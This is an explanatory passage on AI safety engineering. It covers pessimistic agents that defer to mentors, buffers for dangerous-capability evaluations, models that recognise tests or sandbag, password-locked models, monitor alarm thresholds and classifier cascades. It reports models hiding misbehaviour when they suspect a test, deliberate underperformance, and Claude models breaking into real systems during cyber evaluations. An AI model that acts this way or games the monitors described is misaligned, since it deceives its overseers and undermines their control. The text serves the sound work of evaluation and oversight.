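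Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, it samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor according to their weights, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. It defers to the mentor if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random amount, or if that value is zero.

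Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the starting weight of the true model and c depends on how complicated E is. The mentor may still cause E.

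The proof uses a second model, identical to the true one except that all reward stops forever once E happens. Until E happens, both models make the same predictions, so no evidence can count against the second one. If β is high enough to keep the second model in the set, any plan that causes E is worth nothing in the worst case. The agent therefore avoids E even if nobody has told it what E is or that E is bad.

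The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 95% guarantee needs β of at least 0.9999995. At β = 0.95 the formula gives a large negative number, so there is no guarantee. Letting the mentor act for a long time first can help, because the true model gains weight. Cohen and Hutter note that their agent can be computed in practice only when the set of models is very simple.

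The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would also avoid being the first to do something useful. It can still improve on the mentor by choosing better among actions that have precedents. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a coin, although heads gives twice the reward. Both choices have precedents, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

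A guarantee that the agent will match the mentor "in the long run" is weaker than it sounds, because it compares the two from whatever state the agent has reached. An agent that has already ruined its prospects can still meet it, since the mentor could do no better from there. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts where the agent started. They prove that the average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both go to zero, even when some mistakes are permanent.

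Their agent asks for help in situations unlike those it has seen, on the assumption that similar situations call for similar actions. Learning can be very slow. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on the average shortfall shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of steps. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and about 4 million times as many when n is 10.

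### Handing over to a safe policy

A robot can't wait for a person to answer 60 times a second, but it can switch to a cautious policy prepared beforehand. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, present a method called SOOPER that does this. Before each action, it checks whether

cost so far + pessimistic future cost < budget.

The future cost is the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the safe policy. Suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 6. The predicted future cost is 2, with an allowance of 1 for uncertainty. The total is 9, so the robot takes the action. In a less familiar place, the allowance might be 3, which would bring the total to 11, so the safe policy would take over.

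Finding the worst case over all plausible models would take too much computation. SOOPER instead adds a penalty to the predicted cost wherever its model is uncertain, and Wendl and colleagues prove that with a large enough penalty the result is at least as high as the worst case. (The learned cost critics described earlier use similar penalties.)

The robot practises in a simulation built from its learned model. Each attempt ends as soon as the safe policy would take over, and the robot then receives only a pessimistic estimate of the reward the safe policy would get. This teaches it to do better without needing the safe policy. It also gets a bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain. As the model improves, the allowance for its uncertainty shrinks and the safe policy takes over less often.

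If the safe policy really is safe, the model's uncertainty is calibrated, and some conditions on noise and smoothness hold, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode with high probability. The practical version estimates uncertainty from disagreement among neural networks, which may not meet these conditions. It still stayed within the limits in all five simulated tasks where the robot had trained under the wrong physics, and it earned at least as much reward as any other method that did so. On a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, SOOPER ended with about twice the safe policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout learning.

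*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that starts with a safe policy and adds an allowance to every estimated cost. The allowance has to be large enough that a policy within the budget on the inflated costs is also within it on the true ones. A larger allowance adds nothing to this guarantee and makes the agent too conservative to earn a high reward.

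An earlier algorithm, DOPE, used an allowance whose main part grows in proportion to H, the number of steps in an episode. In the new one, DOPE+, it grows with √H. Both keep to the budget in every episode with high probability, but DOPE+ has a lower bound on *regret*, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best policy that stays within the budget, by a factor of about √H. The bound also depends on how much of the budget the safe policy leaves unused. With a budget of 10, a safe policy that uses 9 gives a bound five times as high as one that uses 5.

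### When every action looks too dangerous

The main objection to worst-case rules is that they forbid almost every action if the set of hypotheses is broad enough, because someone can nearly always write down a hypothesis under which the action leads to disaster. Cohen and Hutter mention earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good, and Bengio and colleagues list overcautiousness first among their open problems.

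Evidence removes some of these hypotheses. If someone tries the action in the table once and no harm follows, C's weight falls from 1% to about 0.1%, because that outcome had only a 10% chance under C. But someone has to take the risk of trying the action, which is why a mentor is useful. Evidence can't remove a hypothesis that predicts disaster only in circumstances that have never arisen.

Another reply is to compare each action with the safest one available. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives an example in which the best action has a 75% chance of avoiding an unsafe state. An absolute limit of 60% allows only actions with at least a 60% chance. A relative limit of 60% allows any action with at least 0.6 × 75% = 45%. If the best chance were 50%, the absolute limit would forbid every action, while the relative limit would allow any with at least 30%. A relative limit always allows at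 least one action, but the actions it allows may be very dangerous. When no action meets the absolute limit, the designer can instead have the agent take the safest one.

The 2026 version of the Scientist AI guardrail compares giving an answer with withholding it. It blocks the answer only if

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld

reaches a threshold. If harm is 30% likely either way, the difference is zero and the answer goes through, whereas an absolute limit of 2% would block every answer. If releasing the answer raises the probability from 0.1% to 1.44%, the difference is about 2.7, and a threshold of 1 blocks it. Many small increases could still add up to a large one, so the designer also needs a limit on the total.

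These replies answer the objection only where a trustworthy alternative exists, such as a mentor, a safe policy or the option of saying nothing. Sometimes refusing is dangerous too, as when a parent asks what to do about a child who has swallowed poison. If one plausible hypothesis gives answering a 90% chance of doing harm and another gives refusing the same chance, comparing worst cases doesn't favor either option. To choose, the designer has to go back to weighting the hypotheses by how likely they are.

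## Setting safety margins in dangerous-capability evaluations

The harm that a model's answers about poisons or viruses could do depends on what the model knows and how well it can guide someone through a long task. Developers therefore test a new model before they decide how to guard it. Many compare the results with a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which they have said they will add stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives one such threshold, which a model reaches if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

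Nobody can directly test whether an AI model would help people build a biological weapon without letting them try to build one. Testers instead use proxy tasks, such as exercises in acquiring a virus, and infer the dangerous ability from the scores. A developer that expects danger at a score of 80 might add safeguards at 60, a margin of 20 points. The right margin depends mostly on how far the test is likely to understate what the model can do.

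### Why a test can understate a model's ability

A model may score 40% with a plain prompt and 60% with a search tool and several attempts at each question. Testers have little time to find such improvements, whereas people who want to misuse a model can spend months looking for them. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had ten working days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 when it assessed how well the model could do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own.

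A model can also become more useful after the test, as developers keep fine-tuning it and other people write better *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools, plan and retry. Scaffolding is still a key factor in raising what AI systems can do, according to the British trade association techUK's summary of a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

Proxy tasks can understate or overstate risk. The experts Anthropic consulted thought that a model would add to the risk mostly by helping with long processes that need repeated interactions. A quiz of single questions may understate the danger because it doesn't test whether a model can work out why a step in such a process failed. The quiz may also overstate the danger, because someone who gets perfect written instructions can still fail in the laboratory. A developer should find out which way its proxy errs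 before adding a safety margin.

Some models also suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The technical paper behind this, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), finds that many of the properties people rely on to oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

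Considering the possibility of a test is different from acting on it, so the 96% doesn't show how far the results were too favourable. But the worst case is easy to calculate. Let a be the share of tests in which the model suspects a test, r its rate of bad behaviour when it suspects nothing, and s its rate when it does. Then

observed rate = (1 − a) × r + a × s.

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect it is being tested, and never when it does. If it suspects this in 96% of tests, testers observe a misbehavior rate of 0.4%, which is 25 times too low. If it suspects this in 99.5% of tests, the observed rate is 200 times too low. A multiplier that was right for last year's model could therefore be far too small for this year's.

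A clean result is weaker evidence of safety when the model suspects it is being tested. If testers run 1,000 tests and see no bad behaviour, they can normally be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in all but 40 of them, the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour when it doesn't suspect a test is about 7%.

A model that suspects it is being tested could also distort tests of ability by deliberately answering dangerous questions badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

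### Measuring the elicitation gap

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the capabilities testers brought out of a model and those the best available methods could have brought out. Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published results for techniques such as tool use, better prompts and scaffolding. They found that getting the same improvement through additional training would have taken more than 5 times as much computing power for most of the techniques, and more than 20 times as much for some. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

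These figures come from older models, and each applies only to the benchmark used to measure it. Developers now train many of the same techniques into their models before release, so testers probably get part of the gain without applying the techniques themselves. A developer can't assume the remaining gain is small and has to measure it on its own model and tasks.

To test elicitation methods, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without it. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered it in full. When they could only score the model's answers, reinforcement learning still often worked. They warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, for example because the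 model is better at the task than any person, so elicitation may be least dependable for the most capable models.

Testers can also track how the score rises with effort. Suppose a model scores 40 after one day of work on prompts and tools, 50 after two, 55 after four and 57.5 after eight. Each doubling of effort adds half as much as the one before, so if the pattern continues, the score will level off at 60. The developer can then correct the last result by adding 2.5 points. If the scores had been 40, 50, 60 and 70, the developer would know only that the model can reach at least 70. Even a curve that levels off doesn't account for techniques that nobody has invented yet.

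### Sizing a buffer

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, measured its safety margin, which it called a buffer, in *effective compute*, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. A model trained with twice the computing power, using methods that are twice as efficient, has four times the effective compute. Anthropic planned to test its models at every fourfold rise in effective compute, and it aimed for tests that would trigger at one-sixth of the level at which a model would become dangerous.

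If we call the test's trigger level 1, danger begins at 6. A model that just misses the trigger can grow to almost 4 before the next test, which leaves a margin of 6 / 4 = 1.5. If someone then finds a new way of using the model that triples its level, it reaches 4 × 3 = 12, twice the danger level. The policy also required new tests after every three months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods, so the buffer had to cover only the gains made between tests.

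The general rule is

buffer ≥ testing interval × elicitation gap × gains before the next test,

with each term a multiple of effective compute. A developer that uses its best estimate for the last two terms will find the buffer too small about half the time, so it needs higher values. But taking a high value for each term separately can add more caution than the developer meant to.

Suppose a developer's best estimate of the elicitation gap is a factor of 2, and it is 95% sure that the factor is at most 4. It has the same estimates for later gains. Multiplying the two high values gives 16, but both factors are unlikely to be that high at once. If they are independent and log-normally distributed, the developer can be 95% sure that their product is at most 10.7. With a fourfold testing interval, the buffer should then be about 43 (4 × 10.7) rather than 64 (4 × 16). If the same new technique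 would raise both factors, they are not independent, and the right figure is closer to 64.

Buffers this large are burdensome. If a developer's effective compute grows tenfold a year, it will use up a factor of 6 in about nine months, the leftover factor of 1.5 in about two, and a factor of 43 in about 20. With a factor of 43, the developer would have to add safeguards 20 months before it expected danger, possibly to models it has already released. Testing at every twofold rise would halve the buffer but require more testing.

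The developer also has to convert the buffer into points on the test. If scores rise by 10 points with each doubling of effective compute, a factor of 6 equals about 26 points, so the test should trigger at 54 if the danger level is 80. This conversion works only while scores rise steadily. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists sudden changes with scale as another of its limitations, and if an ability appears all at once, a buffer based on the earlier trend will be too small.

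In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on preset tests and instead required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that preset tests could miss new risks or be far more conservative than the threshold required, and that the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but lengthened the three-month interval to six months.

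### Acting when danger can't be ruled out

In an affirmative case, the developer must show that a model is safe enough for weaker safeguards. Under Anthropic's version of the rule, the stronger safeguards apply if a model reaches the threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it.

Anthropic applied the rule in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It had judged an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the weapons threshold, but had noticed some improvement on proxy tasks. It therefore decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet found them necessary, to practise using them. Opus 4 then did clearly better on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed the AI Safety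 Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which includes classifiers and controls against theft of the model's parameters, so it applied the standard and continued testing. It reserved the right to remove the protections if it found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Anthropic said openly that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it was cautious in its decision rather than inflating its estimate. It also still distinguished between models. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same release, had improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold.

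OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it extended the practice to cybersecurity, treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level.

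Google DeepMind creates a safety margin by setting an alert threshold below each critical capability level in its framework. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. The alert leads to closer testing and earlier work on safeguards, without requiring the company to describe the model as more dangerous than the company thinks it is.

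Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's large-scale risks are acceptable. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026. The margin has to allow for improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and people getting round the safeguards. The code does not specify how large the margin must be. A developer could use a buffer, an alert threshold or a precautionary classification, as long as it can justify the size.

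Anthropic moved further from fixed rules in its February 2026 policy. It dropped lists of required controls for future models, which it considered too rigid, and now describes the argument a developer should be able to make at each threshold. For help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, for example, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against this risk. For some of the more advanced thresholds, it says it can't commit to the full recommendations alone, because if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

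*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an exchange about this change. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objected that the policy abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the new version as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility helps when tests go out of date within months, but it also leaves more to the judgement of the company that wants to release the model. Anthropic concedes in the policy that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment.

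A precautionary classification protects people only if the safeguards are running. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had not covered traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models, from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access. A review found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said that other failures of this kind were now more likely. The change was a correction, because the earlier assessment had not accounted for these platforms.

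### When every new model might be dangerous

Setting a safety margin requires a test that can still distinguish between models' abilities. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't set a limit. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects of several weeks, but it also needed past trends and some information from Anthropic to reach this judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that by November, abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's clearest evaluations have *saturated*, meaning that scores are too close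 to the maximum to show further improvement.

If every new model scores 98 on a test whose danger threshold is 80, the test is saturated and can't show that any of them is below the threshold. "We can't rule it out" is then true of every new model, so it is less informative. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous. A good test clears 72 of the 90 harmless models and none of the dangerous ones. Of the 28 it doesn't clear, 10 are dangerous, so a model that isn't cleared has a 36% chance of being dangerous. A saturated test clears none of the 100, so that chance stays at 10%, the same as before the test.

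Applying the safeguards to all 100 models may still be right. Under the expected-cost rule, a developer should do so even if the chance that a model is dangerous is only 10%, provided a missed danger is more than nine times as bad as an unnecessary safeguard. But the developer loses a way to decide which models need more than the standard protection, and people who see the same warning on every release are likely to stop paying attention to it.

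When models saturate a written test, a harder one can be informative for a while. Researchers can also run an *uplift trial*, in which they give some volunteers a model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how well the two groups do on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. The trial measures how much the model helps people, so it can remain informative after written tests have saturated. Amodei cites concerning results from biological uplift trials as one reason for Anthropic's strong safeguards.

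Uplift trials need many volunteers, and small trials require large safety margins. If 10 of 50 people succeed without the model and 20 of another 50 succeed with it, the difference is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 38 points. A cautious developer that uses the upper end would plan for 38 points. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 11 to 29 points, and the developer could plan for 29.

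### Moving the threshold

A developer can also remove a margin by redefining what counts as dangerous. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. By August 2026 it covered AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic assessed that its models may significantly help relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. That assessment would have made it hard to say the models were below the old threshold.

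Some changes of this kind are justified. In 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt without human help into a checkpoint, so reaching it now prompts more testing instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. Anthropic had set the original threshold partly as a placeholder while it learned more about the danger, and it later concluded that the abilities described in the threshold didn't call for ASL-3 safeguards. A threshold shouldn't stay permanently so low that it triggers costly safeguards for models that pose little risk.

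Developers usually decide that a threshold is too strict just when their models reach it. Anthropic's policy requires the board to approve changes after consulting a trust that also elects directors, and the company must publish each new version with a record of the differences. It would help more if developers also reported how their current models fare under both the old and new wording. Readers could then see whether the models had become safer or the definition had changed.

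### What outside reviewers could confirm

Besides the biological finding, Anthropic's August 2026 report raised the risk rating for catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, in which models act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating to reflect uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The new rating is a deliberate overestimate if those arguments are sound, but at least partly a correction if the incidents show that the arguments are incomplete. Anthropic gave both ratings and its reason for choosing the higher one, so readers can judge.

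In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

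So the conclusion depends mostly on the models' limits, which are getting harder to establish. It could be right about the models of July 2026 but give little reassurance about those of 2027. The review was also light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

METR (2026) had found a similar gap between conclusion and evidence in May. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. The report drew on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and counted one missing answer as a negative. Evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations, persuaded METR. A developer can get the right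 answer from a weak assessment, so a run of correct ratings doesn't by itself show that the method would detect a dangerous model.

The two organisations came closest to disagreeing about a margin in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's February policy had set the threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The company changed this threshold too before its August report, where it said AI had made its own research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

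Suppose the best estimate of such a speed-up is 1.6 and the plausible range is 1.2 to 2.2. If the threshold is 2, a developer that acts on the best estimate will treat it as not yet crossed, while one that acts on the upper end will treat it as crossed, even if they agree on all the evidence. The real uncertainty may be this wide, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. An early-warning threshold should trigger on the upper end of the range, so that the warning comes before there is proof that the threshold has been crossed.

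A margin above the best estimate still makes sense where a test is more likely to understate a danger than overstate it, and where safeguards take months to build. The METR reviews suggest that developers should be much less confident about the size of the margin.

### Setting and recording a margin

1. Write down the harm, the people who might cause it and the level of help that would matter, before testing the model. Choose proxy tasks and note whether each is more likely to understate or overstate that help.
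2. Measure the elicitation gap. Give the model tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts, plot the score against effort, and treat it as a lower bound if it is still rising. Check the method on a model with a deliberately hidden ability.
3. Estimate how often the model suspects a test, and calculate the bound on bad behaviour from the unsuspected tests alone.
4. Forecast how much the model could improve before the next test. Combine this with the elicitation gap and the testing interval, and check that the resulting buffer leaves enough time to install the safeguards.
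5. Use more than one trigger. An early, easily measured one can start closer testing and preparation, and a later one can require full safeguards.
6. Decide in advance what to do if a test saturates. Apply the safeguards as a precaution, label the decision "unable to rule out" instead of "dangerous", and set a date for a harder test or an uplift trial.
7. Record the raw score, the correction, the margin and the reason for each as separate entries. For a raw score of 52, a correction of 5 for weak elicitation and a margin of 15 for later gains, the record should show a best estimate of 57 and a figure of 72 for deciding on safeguards.
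8. Record the forecast for the next test as well, and compare it with the result. If the corrected scores keep turning out too low, increase the correction.
9. If the threshold changes, report the model's standing under the old and the new definitions, and have someone who gains nothing from the release review the reason.

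## Choosing the level at which a monitor raises an alarm

A developer that can't rule out that its model is dangerous usually puts a monitor on the model's traffic, and has to choose the score at which the monitor flags a request. With a lower score, the monitor misses fewer harmful requests but raises more false alarms. Because harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones, false alarms usually increase much faster than catches.

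Suppose a service gets a million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. The company is considering two thresholds:

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 80 (80%) | 95 (95%) |
| Harmless requests flagged | about 1,000 (0.1%) | about 20,000 (2%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 7.4% | 0.5% |

B catches 15 more harmful requests than A but raises about 19,000 more false alarms, or about 1,270 for each extra catch. B is therefore better only if a miss is at least about 1,270 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, the expected-cost rule means blocking any request with at least a 0.08% chance of being harmful.

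Suppose a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm. The daily loss is then 100 × 500 = 50,000 units with no monitor, 20 × 500 + 1,000 = 11,000 with A, and 5 × 500 + 20,000 = 22,500 with B. A is the better choice, although B is still better than no monitor. If the company divides all of B's false alarms by all its catches, it gets only 210 per catch, which makes B look much better because it compares B with no monitor instead of with A.

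A setting between A and B may be better than either. If a third setting catches 90 harmful requests and flags 0.5% of harmless ones, the loss is 10 × 500 + 5,000 = 10,000. Moving from A to this setting adds 400 false alarms per extra catch, and moving from there to B adds 3,000 per extra catch. The company should compare each setting with its nearest neighbours, because comparing only A with B averages these two rates.

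The number of extra false alarms for each extra catch also depends on the base rate. Under B, it would be about 127 if 1,000 of the million requests were harmful, and about 12,700 if only 10 were.

### What happens to a flagged request

So far every false alarm has cost the same and every catch has prevented all the harm. Both depend on what the company does with a flag. In general, B is worth choosing over A if a miss costs at least

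extra false alarms per extra catch × cost of a false alarm / share of the harm prevented.

The costs and shares below are invented, with the refusal of one harmless request counting as 1 unit:

| Response to a flag | Cost of a false alarm | Share of harm prevented | A miss must cost at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the request | 1 | 100% | 1,270 |
| Fall back to a weaker model | 0.1 | 80% | 160 |
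| Answer, then have a person review it | 2 | 50% | 5,100 |
| Answer and log it | 0.001 | 5% | 25 |

If a fallback model answers flagged requests, a user whose harmless request is flagged still gets an answer, so the company can set a lower threshold. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that at Fable 5's launch in June, the safeguards passed queries to Claude Opus 4.8 in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't comparable with B's 2%.

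Logging costs almost nothing per request, but it doesn't stop the answer, so it helps only if someone later uses the log to close an account or improve the monitor. Human review is the worst option here because using staff time is a bigger loss than annoying a user, and the review comes after the answer.

The company could use both thresholds, blocking requests that reach A's and logging those that reach only B's. The 15 extra catches would then come with 19,000 more log entries but no additional refusals.

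### When reviewers can't read every flag

If a review takes five minutes, A's 1,080 flags a day take 90 hours to review. That requires 15 people who each spend six hours a day reviewing. B's 20,095 flags a day would require about 280 people.

Suppose the company has only the 15 reviewers. Under A, they read every flag and find all 80 harmful requests. Under B, they can read about 5% of the flags. If they read those in the order they arrive, they find about 5 harmful requests a day, so the more sensitive monitor catches far fewer.

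They can avoid this by reading the highest-scoring requests first. The top 1,080 are the ones A would have flagged, so they find the same 80 and gain nothing from the lower threshold. But they can't do this if a designer has inflated and capped the scores, because the scores are then no longer distinct.

### Checking suspicious requests twice

A company can also put a second, more accurate check between the monitor and the response. The monitor uses little compute, so it scores every request and passes the suspicious ones to the second check, which uses more compute and makes the decision. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces such *cascades* to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on detecting objects in images, where a layer that used little compute quickly rejected most candidates.

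Suppose the cheap check uses setting B and sends 95 harmful requests and 20,000 harmless ones to the expensive check. If the expensive check catches 92% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, the company catches 87 harmful requests and gets 1,000 false alarms. That is seven more catches than with setting A, with no more false alarms. If the expensive check costs 30 times as much per request as the cheap check, the two checks together cost 1 + 0.02 × 30 = 1.6 units per request, compared with 30 for running the expensive check on everything.

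The first check, which uses less computing than the second, is a good one to make oversensitive on purpose. A false alarm there only uses some extra computing, but a harmful request that it misses never reaches the second check. At most 80 harmful requests could have reached the second check if the first had used setting A.

Anthropic had this problem in 2026, when it searched its records for cases where Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth. Anthropic then ran a simple scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (1.9%) that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents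 and no others of similar or worse severity.

Cascades work best when the two checks make different mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on using language models to test computer systems for weaknesses, works through a case where 5% of suspected weaknesses are real. One check catches 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 30% of the rest. The other catches 85% and wrongly flags 10%. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply, so requiring both flags catches 76.5% and wrongly flags 3%. Compared with using the first check alone, this raises the share of flags that are right from 14% to 57%. For every 1,000 suspected weaknesses, people have to read 67 reports instead of 330, but they see fewer of the real ones.

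The paper warns that two checks built from the same model with different prompts tend to fail on the same inputs, calling such a pair "one detector with extra latency". In the million-request example, if the expensive check also flagged half of the cheap check's false alarms instead of 5%, the company would be left with 10,000 false alarms.

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) describes another way to combine two checks, which it calls screening. The expensive check reads only the requests that the cheap one didn't flag, and the system flags a request if either check does. In a test on requests that combine text and images, screening raised the share of harmful requests caught from 88.0% to 92.3% and the false positive rate from 2.6% to 4.3%. It sent 58% of requests to the expensive check and cost only 1.7 times less than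 sending all of them. These figures imply that nearly half the test requests were harmful. Screening would save almost nothing in ordinary traffic, where the cheap check flags very few requests and the expensive one would have to read the rest. The paper also criticises an earlier implementation that paired the low cost of using the expensive check only to confirm flags with the detections of screening, which no real system could achieve.

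Some designers fix the percentage of cases that get a second check instead of fixing the threshold. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes a monitor that uses little compute to score every case, with a set percentage then going to a monitor that uses more. It compares sending the cases with the highest scores, the lowest, or those around the median, where the first monitor might be least certain. With only 100 harmful requests in a million, the median request is almost certainly harmless, so the company in the example should send the requests with the highest scores.

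Adding stages can greatly reduce the number of alerts that people have to review. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a two-day test of a system that looks for cyberattacks in computer logs. Each day, simple detectors reduced 422,509 events to 4,732 signals, and another step combined these into 85 alerts for a language model to judge. Another 21 rare, severe signals skipped the model. Analysts saw 42 to 47 alerts a day, of which 2 or 3 were false. The detectors cost a hundredth of a cent a day, while the language model cost 7 or 76 cents, depending on which one the researchers used.

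### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's alarm levels are the best documented for any language model in public use. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution. They had a language model write examples of each kind, then trained two classifiers on the examples. One checks the user's request, and the other scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold.

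They built the prototype to be as hard to get past as possible, without much regard for false alarms. They invited 405 people to attack it, offering up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works on most questions in a subject. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would be 440,000 refusals a day in the example.

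For the next version, the designers set limits on false positives and then chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. For instance, on multi-message chats from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate. This approach is practical when nobody can quantify how harmful a missed attack is. The limit still implies how much weight a missed attack gets relative to a false positive, and the designers could work out that weight afterwards by checking how many more attacks a slightly looser limit would have caught.

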